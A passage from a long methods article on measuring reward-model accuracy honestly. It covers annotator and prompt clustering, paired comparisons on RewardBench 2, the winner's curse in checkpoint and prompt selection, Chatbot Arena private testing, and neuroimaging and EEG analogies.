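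They then drew smaller samples from the same data to imitate separate research groups. With 25 people, about the size of a typical imaging study, a correlation could be off by 0.52 in either direction, so two groups could easily reach opposite conclusions. About 5% of the associations replicated in a second sample of the same size when samples had fewer than 500 people, rising to 25% with 1,964 people. Detecting one of the stronger correlations (0.06) with 80% power required about 2,200 people at p < 0.05, and about 9,500 after correcting for the number of tests.

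These figures are for single brain measures. Many researchers instead combine thousands of measures in one predictive model, which Marek and colleagues found worked better. But the average correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.46 in the data used to build the models to 0.17 in new data.

In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) objected that the 0.46 came from testing models on the data used to train them. When they used cross-validation, the average exaggeration disappeared, even in small samples. In scans of young adults from the Human Connectome Project, they needed only 75 to 500 people for 80% power and reliable replication on five of six measures. One of the five was age, which is much easier to predict from a brain scan than most psychological traits.

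Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, ran the same code on 64 associations in a larger and more diverse dataset of children from 21 sites. The share that replicated was 31% with 1,000 people in the training sample, 14% with 500 and zero with 75. They also pointed out that published correlations look more like results from training data than results from held-out data, although cross-validation is supposed to be standard.

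Both sides are largely right. Cross-validation stops a small study from being wrong on average, but it can't make a single estimate precise or correct for selective publication. The required sample depends on the size of the effect. Marek and colleagues themselves accept small samples for studies that compare tasks within the same person, where effects are larger.

Better design can also reduce the number of people needed. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, sampled people from a large dataset to study how grey matter volume changes with age. They needed about 200 people for 80% replicability when most of the sample was near the middle of the age range, but fewer than 100 when they sampled more of the youngest and oldest. A developer could get a similar benefit by testing a reward model only on pairs with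 one clearly better response, but the conclusion would apply only to such pairs.

If a reward model's true accuracy is 78%, about 25 independent pairs will usually be enough to show that it does better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Detecting a small difference between two models takes far more pairs. A developer who tests each model on separate pairs needs about 7,000 pairs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 78% and 76%.

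### Why more people cannot replace more stimuli

A neuroscientist who shows ten angry faces to people in a scanner usually wants to learn about angry faces in general. The faces are then a sample, just as the people are. For years, the standard analysis of fMRI data allowed for differences between people but treated the stimuli as fixed, as if they were the only ones of interest. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 experiments and found that 63 should have allowed for differences between stimuli. They knew of no imaging study that had done so for both people and stimuli.

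If *n* people all see the same *m* stimuli, the variance of the average response is roughly

P/n + S/m + E/(nm)

where *P* is the variance between people, *S* the variance between stimuli, and *E* the remaining noise. Adding people shrinks the first and last terms but leaves *S*/*m* untouched. Suppose *P* and *S* are both 1 and *E* is 4 (invented values). With 100 people and ten stimuli, the variance is 0.114. With 1,000 people it is still 0.101, because almost all of it comes from the stimuli. The standard analysis leaves out *S*/*m*, so it would put the variance for 100 people at 0.014 and make the standard error about a third of what it should be.

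Westfall and colleagues reanalyzed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 faces, half angry and half fearful, and three simple shapes. They measured each effect in the amygdala by *z*, the size of the effect divided by its uncertainty. In the standard analysis, the response was stronger to faces than to shapes (*z* = 26) and stronger to angry faces than to fearful ones (*z* = 3.3). When the analysis allowed for differences between stimuli, these values fell to 2.8 and 0.7. The estimated responses hardly changed, but there was no longer evidence of a difference between angry and fearful faces.

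The drop may be somewhat exaggerated because, in many of the datasets, everyone saw the stimuli in the same order, so an effect of order can look like a difference between stimuli. But a comparison of two other tasks supports the main point. In one, nearly everyone heard the same six stories, and allowing for differences between stimuli reduced the average *z* by 45%. In the other, the software drew arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, and the reduction was 4%.

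The prompts and annotators in a reward model's test are samples in the same way. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 labels by asking a large crowd to compare responses to just 20 prompts. The model may happen to do well on those 20 prompts, and adding more people wouldn't reveal that. Likewise, if only five people provided all the labels, even thousands of prompts can't show how well the model predicts the judgments of people in general.

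### The margin of error for the 78% example

If the developer's 2,000 pairs were independent, the standard error of the 78% would be

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0093, or 0.93 points

The 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or ±1.8 points. But the pairs are not independent, because each of the 40 annotators labelled 50 of them.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how strong this dependence is. Here it is the correlation between the model's results (right or wrong) on two pairs labelled by the same annotator. With *m* pairs per annotator, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

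1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose *ρ* is 0.05, an invented value. Even a value this small gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 with 50 pairs per annotator. The 2,000 pairs then carry only as much information as about 580 independent ones (2,000 / 3.45). The standard error rises to 1.72 points and the 95% interval widens to ±3.4 points, from 74.6% to 81.4%.

The developer can check this by calculating the model's accuracy separately for each annotator. If accuracy didn't depend on the annotator, chance would give the 40 accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.9 points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation would be about 10.9 points. Dividing 10.9 by √40 gives the same standard error of 1.72 points.

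The prompts add some further uncertainty, because each one supplies four pairs. If two pairs with the same prompt have a correlation of 0.10 (also invented), and the effects of prompts and annotators simply add up, the design effect becomes

1 + 49 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.10 = 3.75

The interval widens only slightly, to ±3.5 points, because each prompt affects only four pairs, while each annotator affects 50. Even a correlation of 0.30 would widen it only to ±3.8. In the imagined test with 20 prompts, each prompt would affect 100 labels, and a correlation of 0.10 would widen the interval to ±6 points before accounting for the annotators.

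A developer who claims only that the model agrees with these 40 people can leave the annotators out of the calculation, but a claim about the wider population they came from requires including them.

The next table shows what other designs would achieve if the score stayed at 78% and the correlation within annotators stayed at 0.05. It leaves out the effect of prompts.

| Annotators | Pairs each | Total pairs | Equivalent independent pairs | 95% interval (points) |
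|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 | ±3.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,379 | ±2.2 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±1.8 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 771 | ±2.9 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 5,797 | ±1.1 |

Ten times as many labels from the same 40 people would narrow the interval by only half a point. Spreading the original 2,000 labels over 200 people would narrow it more, at no extra labelling cost. However many pairs they label, 40 people can never provide more information than 800 independent pairs (40 / 0.05).

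Imaging researchers face a similar choice between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) found that the two are roughly interchangeable for scans of up to 20 minutes, after which adding people helps more. With 200 people and 14-minute scans, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores was 0.33. Scanning for about four times as long raised it to 0.40, while scanning 3.5 times as many people raised it to 0.45.

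But each new participant costs money to recruit, so the cheapest design scanned fewer people for longer. Using 30-minute scans instead of 10-minute scans saved 22% on average. Ooi and colleagues were studying how well models learn, not a test's margin of error, but the costs work in much the same way. A developer who must recruit and train every annotator will probably want more than one label from each.

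### What a gap on a benchmark means

Published reward model scores need the same treatment, especially for small categories. RewardBench 2 divides its 1,865 prompts into six categories of very different sizes. The table gives the scores of the benchmark's top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with margins of error calculated as if the prompts were independent.

| Category | Prompts | Score | 95% interval (points) |
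|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | ±3.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3% | ±7.3 |
| Maths | 183 | 77.6% | ±6.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | ±1.7 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 98.4% | ±1.1 |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | 102 | 81.2% | about ±7.6 |

The margin for ties is approximate because Malik and colleagues score that category on accuracy and also check that the model doesn't strongly prefer one correct answer to another.

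The overall score is a plain average of the six categories, so the 102 prompts about ties count as much as the 495 about focus. By the figures in the table, ties and instruction following have 14% of the prompts but contribute about two thirds of the variance of the overall score. The top model averages 84.1%, with a margin of about ±2.1 points. It leads the second model by 2.0 points, but the margin on that lead is about ±3.0 if we treat the two scores as independent, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

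The precise instruction-following category tests whether a reward model detects when a response breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". The Skywork model scored 66.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 61.9%. On 160 prompts, these scores correspond to 106 and 99 correct choices, a difference of seven. If the two scores were independent, the 4.4-point gap would have a standard error of 5.4 points and a 95% interval from about −6 to +15.

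Both models faced the same prompts, however, so a paired comparison is better. Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the prompts on which one succeeds and the other fails matter. If the Skywork model alone is right on *b* prompts and Gemini alone on *c*, the gap and its standard error are

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

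Here *b* − *c* is 7 and *n* is 160. The published scores aren't enough to calculate *b* + *c*, the number of prompts on which only one model was right, so the table covers three possible values.

| Prompts only one model got right | Split (Skywork–Gemini) | Gap and 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 75, about what independent models would give | 41–34 | 4.4 ± 10.6 |
| 45 | 26–19 | 4.4 ± 8.2 |
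| 9 | 8–1 | 4.4 ± 3.6 |

In an exact test, p is the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. It is 0.04 for 8–1 and 0.07 for 9–2, so the gap is significant only if the two models differed on nine prompts or fewer. That seems very unlikely, because one is a dedicated reward model, the other is a general-purpose judge, and each got more than 50 prompts wrong. Malik and colleagues also tried two prompting styles for each judge and reported the better one, which if anything favours Gemini. The scores are not a good reason to prefer either model for following precise instructions.

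These results don't show that the models are equally good, either. Suppose the true gap is 4.4 points and the models typically differ on 45 of the 160 prompts. The test would then have about 18% power, which is lower than Button's median for neuroscience. An observed gap would have to reach about 8 points to be significant, so anyone who reported only significant gaps would report nearly double the true gap. Reaching 80% power would require about 1,150 prompts with a paired comparison and about 1,900 with an unpaired one.

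Pairing helps more when the models are similar. Suppose a rival to the developer's model scores 76% on the same 2,000 pairs, and only one of the two models is right on 200 of them, with one model right on 120 and the other on 80 (invented figures). The two-point gap has a margin of ±1.4 points with pairing and ±2.6 without it. Pairing also removes some of the uncertainty from annotators, because someone with unusual tastes will tend to lower both scores. If the difference between the models had an intraclass correlation of 0.01 within annotators, the margin would be ±1.7 points, and the gap would still be significant.

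### Planning the test

1. Decide how precise the answer must be. For an interval of ±2 points around 78%, the developer needs about 1,650 independent pairs.
2. Multiply by the design effect, using a correlation from a pilot study or an earlier test. At 0.05, 50 pairs per annotator means about 5,700 pairs from 114 people. At ten pairs per annotator, about 2,400 pairs from 240 people are enough.
3. Add prompts and annotators before adding labels from the same ones, and give the pairs for each prompt to different annotators. If they all go to one person, a hard prompt and an unusual annotator are difficult to tell apart.
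4. Run rival models on the same pairs and publish the result for every pair, so that others can make paired comparisons.
5. Calculate the interval in a way that respects the groups. If annotators are the main source of uncertainty, one simple method is to draw 40 annotators at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score from all their pairs. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the score varies. Doing the same with prompts shows whether they matter more.
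6. Print the number of prompts and the interval beside every category score. With 100 to 200 prompts, treat a gap of a few points between two models as undecided unless a paired test says otherwise.

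## Choosing the best model without overstating its score

The margins of error in the last section apply to a model that someone chose before seeing its test score. The 78% in the example belongs to the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints. A checkpoint usually comes first partly because it is better than the others and partly because it was luckier on the test pairs. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if the developer tested every checkpoint honestly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it also inflated the brain-imaging correlations when researchers picked voxels by the size of the correlation.

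### Where selection enters

Developers choose more than a checkpoint before publishing an accuracy. A choice is independent of the score if the developer would have made it whatever the test results had been.

| Choice | Score stays independent | Score is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The last one, or the best on separate validation pairs | The best on the test pairs |
| Hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) | Tuned on validation pairs | Tuned until the test score stops rising |
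| Judge prompt | Written and compared on other labelled pairs | Reworded after reading the judge's test errors |
| Scoring rule | Settled before any results | Whichever rule gives the higher figure |
| Filter on test items | Drops pairs for reasons unrelated to the model's answers | Drops pairs the model got wrong |
| Subset | All subjects reported | Only the best subject reported |
| Benchmark | All benchmarks tried are reported | Only the flattering ones reported |

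Rechecking labels only where the model disagrees with them can raise its score but never lower it. This filter is easy to misjudge because some of those labels will be wrong, so rereading them is sensible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 1,560 of 2,000 pairs right, a score of 78%. The developer rereads the 440 pairs it got wrong and finds 40 mistaken labels. Correcting them raises the score to 80%. But if another 20 labels are mistaken among the 1,560 pairs the model got right, correcting those too would bring the score down to 79%.

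Picking the best-scoring subset can inflate a model's score more than picking the best checkpoint, because each subject has its own pairs and therefore its own chance error. If the 2,000 pairs covered ten subjects with 200 pairs each, and the model's true accuracy was 78% in every subject, the best subject would score about 82.5% on average.

### The best of 20 checkpoints

If all 20 checkpoints have the same true accuracy and the 2,000 pairs are independent, each score has a standard error of 0.93 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is too high by 1.87 × 0.93, or about 1.7 points.

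Checkpoints from one training run mostly get the same pairs wrong, however. An easy set of test pairs raises all their scores together and has no effect on which one wins. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected overstatement is

1.87 × √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / n)

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of pairs.

| Test pairs | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, errors correlated at 0.8 |
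|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 2.4 points |

The developer can estimate the correlation from *d*, the share of pairs on which only one of two checkpoints is right. If both checkpoints have about the same accuracy, *p*, then *ρ* = 1 − *d* / (2*p*(1 − *p*)). At 78% accuracy, checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 differ on about 7% of pairs, compared with 34% if they were independent.

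These figures could be too low, because the pairs are not independent. If the differences between checkpoints cluster by annotator and prompt as strongly as the errors did in the last section, all four nearly double.

They could also be too high, because some checkpoints are probably better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true accuracies and *e* the standard deviation of the noise that the candidates don't share. With 20 candidates, the expected overstatement is

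1.87 × e² / √(s² + e²)

In the example with correlated errors, *e* is 0.41 points. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure), the overstatement falls to 0.3 points, and the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy is about 1.7 points above the average checkpoint's. Choosing the best checkpoint is therefore well worth doing, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it as its accuracy.

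### Correcting the winner's score afterwards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement from a leaderboard's own results. They start with a table that has a row for every test item and a column for every model, and then proceed as follows:

1. Draw *m* items at random from the *N* in the benchmark, allowing repeats. By default *m* is *N* to the power 0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 items.
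2. Rank the models on the drawn items.
3. Take the winner's score on those items and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because the small samples are noisier than the full benchmark. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on.

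Drawing fewer than *N* items per resample matters when models are nearly tied. The gaps between their published scores are then mostly due to chance, but they carry over into every resample as if they were real. Smaller resamples add enough noise to outweigh these gaps, so which of the tied models wins varies from one resample to the next, as it would across new sets of items.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks for language models, none of which tests reward models. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 items to 3.86 points on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of the 173 entries were tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the correction was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

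To check the method, they split each benchmark's items in half at random, 200 times. Each time, they picked the leader and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the same model on the other half. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. Both errors are larger than they would be on a full benchmark, because each half contains fewer items.

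Both figures average over many splits, so they describe the bias, not the error in any one score. In a simulation with known accuracies, the correction cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error of a single score (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction can remove the average effect of luck on winners' scores, but it can't measure how much luck affected a particular winner's score.

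The method also assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest and that the table includes every model that competed. The proof further assumes that the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups, which Xu and colleagues call an idealization. The method allows any correlation between the models' errors. When one model is far ahead, the method can correct too much. In a simulation with two models ten points apart, the true overstatement was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18.

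To use this method, the developer in the 78% example would need the saved results of all 20 checkpoints on all 2,000 pairs. An outsider who sees only the winning checkpoint's results can't make the correction. As with the margin of error, the developer would be wise to draw whole annotators or whole prompts instead of single pairs.

### Tuning on the same items again and again

Choosing among 20 checkpoints is one round of selection, but someone tuning a judge's prompt may go through dozens of rounds on the same labelled examples. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) asked a language model to rate how specific students' study goals were and compared its ratings with an expert's on ten conversations. Agreement was 0.222 with the first prompt, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0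 is chance. After they studied the disagreements and reworded the prompt several times, it reached 0.894. Much of that improvement may be real, since the first prompt did not explain what "specific" meant. But they warn that a score on examples used to revise the prompt will be too optimistic.

Hu and Tang measured how inflated such scores become when the process is automatic. In their experiments, a language model rewrote its own instructions over 20 rounds. Each round produced four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of items. They also scored the final version on 600 items that the program had never used. With 16 items for selection, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the unused ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

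Reported scores can rise even when there is no progress at all. When Hu and Tang started a newer model with instructions that were already good, the reported gains from the loops with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the unused items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

To prevent this, Hu and Tang tried several stricter tests for accepting a new version, but none reliably beat simply keeping whichever version scored higher. For example, choosing a version on half of the items and confirming it on the other half gave final results 1.6 points worse on average, though that difference could be noise. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items did remove the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A developer can therefore search greedily, provided that the reported score comes from enough unused data.

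Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose reporting how well a whole tuning process performs on new items, rather than the winner's score on items already used in tuning. In their method, SIREN, the researcher freezes a shortlist of candidates when tuning ends and takes a pool of items not used in tuning. SIREN splits this pool in half ten times. Each time, it weights the candidates based on their scores on one half, then uses those weights to average their scores on the other half. In tests on maths and law questions with 11 open models, reporting the highest score overshot the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it.

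That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting. The default weights are also nearly equal. A candidate with 40% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. A developer who plans to release one checkpoint should pick a single winner on one half and score it on the other.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

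Chatbot Arena, the source of the PPE votes, ranks language models by its visitors' votes and lets developers test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. A company that tests 27 variants and releases the one with the highest score is in the same position as the developer with 20 checkpoints, except that the public never sees the other 26 scores.

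Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. To measure the effect of private testing, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. Each is about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. Publishing only the higher score can still mislead, because with margins of that size the better of two identical copies will score about six points too high on average.

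The two sides disagree much more about how large the effect can get. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants. In one passage they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Arena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the excess shrinks as new votes come in.

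These estimates probably measure different things. If the variants really differ, part of the gain from choosing the best one is a real improvement, at least as judged by Arena's visitors, and it will show up again in new votes. Arena's 11 points measure only the gain from luck. Arena therefore seems to be right about the size of the winner's curse, and Singh and colleagues seem to be right that companies with more private tests have an advantage. Even 11 points could move a model past several rivals, since four models fell within a 17-point range.

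In its first public response, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this misses the objection, because the company can decide which model to release after seeing the scores. Arena has since made its rules stricter. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, 2026, companies may still test several variants, but a model tested privately gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release.

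Fresh votes are the right remedy, but they only partly correct the score if Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would then still be 6.6 points after another 2,000. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further by publishing the scores of all private variants and limiting each company to, for example, three at a time. The operators of a reward model benchmark could at least publish how many models each developer tested before the one on the leaderboard.

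### Seventy analyses of one dataset

A developer can also choose among ways of analysing the same results. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues measured how much this choice matters in neuroscience. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, they gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Every team tested the same nine hypotheses, each predicting that activity in a particular brain region would be related to a particular feature of the task.

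No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, out of a possible maximum of 50%. The share of teams that found support for a hypothesis ranged from 6% to 84%. Other researchers bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, and they expected more positive findings than the teams reported.

The spread among the 70 analyses shows how easily a winner's curse could arise, although it isn't an example of one, because nobody picked the best analysis. For a hypothesis that 37% of the teams supported, a researcher who privately tried five or six reasonable analyses would have had a good chance of finding one that gave the desired answer.

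Despite the disagreement, pooling the teams' statistical maps produced a consensus about which regions were active. Agreement also varies with the method and the question. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), a study of a technique that measures blood oxygen with light, at least 80% of 38 analyses agreed on five of seven hypotheses.

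Evaluating a reward model involves fewer steps than analysing a brain scan, but some of those steps can change the score by several points. Suppose the developer tests an LLM judge that can call ties. Of the 2,000 pairs, it gets 1,404 right and 396 wrong, and calls 200 ties (invented figures).

| How the developer treats ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 78.0% |
| Count each as half right | 75.2% |
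| Count each as wrong | 70.2% |

The averaging rule can matter as much. The top model scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2 when all six categories have equal weight. It would score 88.7% if they were weighted by their number of prompts, because it does best in two of the largest categories. Both rules are defensible, and so are all three ways of treating ties. Combined with five judge prompts, these options give the developer 30 versions of the result to choose from.

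### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means writing a dated analysis plan before seeing the results. For a reward model, the plan should specify the test pairs, any judge prompt, and the rules for choosing the checkpoint, handling ties, averaging results and excluding pairs. It should also list every benchmark the developer will report.

The 70 teams show why the plan needs this much detail. Their hypotheses were fixed in advance, but they still reached different answers because each team chose its own analysis. Even a detailed plan can't show whether another reasonable choice would have changed the result, so the developer also has to report results for the main alternatives next to those for the planned analysis, as in the table of ties.

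Hu and Tang's own study shows why a plan is useful. They wrote down five hypotheses before the first of 336 runs, based partly on an exploratory study with three runs per setting. In that earlier study, one of the loops seemed to make its model worse, but the effect disappeared in the planned study, which had eight runs per setting. Larger selection sets improved the final result on one task but not on another, and none of the three stricter acceptance rules beat the simple one over whole runs. Their clearest success was predicting that the loops' overstatement would shrink with more items. Without the plan, they could have reported only the successes. When they later added runs after seeing some results, they labelled the combined statistics exploratory.

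### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost in the 78% example | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh final test set | 2,000 new labels for the same precision | Nothing, if the developer uses it only once |
| Nested cross-validation | About 500 training runs for 20 settings | It evaluates a training recipe, not one finished model |
| Reusable holdout | Less exact answers, and someone to guard the data | It wears out with use |
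| Statistical correction | The results of all 20 checkpoints on every pair | Choices that nobody recorded |
| Plan fixed in advance | A few hours of work | The winner's curse, unless the plan sets aside separate data |

In each of the five outer rounds of nested cross-validation, the developer sets aside a different fifth of the data and uses an inner cross-validation on the rest to choose the training settings. The developer then retrains with those settings and tests on the part set aside. With 20 settings and five inner folds, this takes 500 training runs, plus five final ones, which is practical for a small classifier but rarely for a full reward model.

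Nested cross-validation adds nothing when there are no parameters to refit. A saved checkpoint gives the same answer on a pair whichever fold the pair is in, so the inner loop would only average the same results in a different order. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren make this point about prompts, as long as the model's output doesn't vary at random. A simple split is enough in these cases. For prompts, they suggest using 10–20% of the labelled data for exploring, 40–60% for choosing among a fixed list of candidates, and 20–30% for the final score.

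Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015 for people who need to use a test set repeatedly. The developer never sees the holdout data directly. A program compares the model's score on the developer's own data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns the first score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. Each result reveals very little about the holdout, so the developer can run many more tests before starting to overfit to it. The method suits the operator of a public benchmark better than a single developer, who can usually save the test set for the end.

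If the developer in the example has not yet chosen a checkpoint, the easiest good option is to split the 500 prompts in half, choose a checkpoint on one half and report its score on the other. If the pairs are treated as independent, this increases the margin of error from ±1.8 to ±2.6 points. With errors correlated at 0.8 and true accuracies that vary by one point, choosing on 1,000 pairs instead of 2,000 makes the selected checkpoint only about 0.1 points worse on average.

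If the developer has already used all 2,000 pairs to choose a model, a small fresh test set may not help much. A score from 200 new pairs has a standard error of 2.9 points. The original 78% is typically off by only about 1.2 points in the correlated case, because it is too high by about 0.8 and has a standard error of about 0.9. The developer would need around 1,200 new pairs to do better. With fewer, it makes more sense to subtract the expected overstatement and report about 77.2%, noting that this was the best of 20. But if the developer also adjusted prompts, filters or scoring rules without keeping a record, the developer can't reliably calculate the correction and needs new pairs.

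## Checking what the score rests on

A developer can keep the test data clean, choose the checkpoint on separate pairs and still misread the result. A good score shows that the model often agrees with the labels, but not how it does so. A confound is a property that correlates with the label in both the training and test sets, so a model that tracks it will pass a held-out test.

### Reading the clock instead of the picture

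Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues, 2017) reported that a neural network could tell from half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. An earlier version of their work (2016), with fewer electrodes, had reached about 40%, and the best previous result they cited was 29% on only 12 categories.

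Six people each looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each category. The researchers never put recordings of the same photograph in both the training and test sets, so the test photographs were new to the classifier. But they showed all 50 photographs from a category in one 25-second block, followed by a blank screen for ten seconds before the next category. EEG signals drift slowly for reasons unrelated to what a person sees, so recordings made close together in time resemble each other. Every test recording came from the same block as many of the training recordings, so a classifier could get the category right by recognising the block.

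Li, Johansen and colleagues, in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, tested this explanation by making new recordings with the same photographs, both in blocks and in random order. Their preprint, *Training on the test set?* (2018), gives these accuracies for one person and one type of neural network:

| Order of the photographs | Labels | Slow signals filtered out | Slow signals left in |
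|---|---|---|---|
| One category per block | True category | 60.5% | 85.9% |
| Random | True category | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random | One arbitrary label per block | 47.7% | 95.4% |

Randomising the order reduced the accuracy to chance. For the last row, the researchers took the random-order recordings and gave every photograph in a block the same meaningless label. The network learned these labels about as well as it had learned the real categories, so it could do so without information about the pictures. The published paper extended the recordings to six people and reported the same broad pattern.

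Tests on the original data also suggested that the classifiers may not have relied on the brain's response to the pictures. Three of four classifiers scored above 90% when given only one millisecond of EEG from a random moment, although the brain's response to a picture unfolds over a much longer period. Filtering out slow signals cut the original network's accuracy from about 93% on the released data to about 32%.

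Li and colleagues also ran a test that kept the blocks. One person did the experiment three times, twice with the categories in one order and once in another. A classifier trained on one run and tested on another scored above chance when both runs used the same order and the slow signals were left in. It fell to chance when the order differed.

### The reply, and a larger experiment

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceded that they had inflated the 83% by inadvertently using unfiltered data. With proper filtering, the original network scored at most 21.8%, but a newer one reached 48.8%. They argued that this remaining accuracy was real.

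Palazzo and colleagues' best evidence came from the blank screens between blocks. A classifier that relies on when a recording was made should label a blank-screen recording as the category shown just before or just after it. Their classifiers did this 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, where chance is 5%. They also repeated the random-order experiment and found accuracy at chance, as their critics had. They blamed the design, arguing that rapidly mixing categories weakens the brain's response and that people who watch pictures for 23 minutes without a break stop paying attention.

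The blank-screen test is a good idea but isn't decisive, because brain activity changes when the pictures stop. A classifier trained on people looking at pictures might therefore fail on blank screens even if it had relied on slow drift. The explanation for the random-order result also raises a problem for the original claim. If decoding works only when each category has its own stretch of time, researchers need to vary the order between runs to show that they are decoding the category. Accuracy was at chance in the one test that did this, although the complaint about long sessions applies to that test too.

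Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues then collected 20 times as much data for *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*. One man viewed 40,000 photographs in random order over ten sessions, each for two seconds with a one-second pause. His EEG showed a clear response to the pictures in all 100 runs, so he was evidently looking at them. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy. The original network scored 2.2% and the newer one from the reply 2.5%, both no better than guessing.

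EEG therefore seems to carry a little information about the kind of object a person sees, but far less than either 83% or 50% suggests. The runs lasted 20 minutes, so inattention could still explain part of the gap. The two groups still disagree. Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs*, added many trials together to reduce noise and reported that two older methods beat chance but the newer network did not. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) published a rebuttal calling that evaluation ineffective and unfair.

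Some later researchers have designed their tests around the critique. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) cites it as a reason to test on kinds of object absent from the training data. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in a dataset recorded in blocks, a classifier mostly confused letters that are neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, rather than only letters that people write with similar movements. If participants wrote the letters in alphabetical order, one would expect a classifier that tracks time to make these mistakes.

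A confound can also distort comparisons between models. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) examined 16 publications that tested classifiers on pictures also used in training, and estimated that their accuracies were 4.5% to 7.4% too high. The overestimate grew by 0.26 points for every extra point of reported accuracy. On that estimate, a reported ten-point lead would shrink to about 7.4 points.

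### Confounds in preference data

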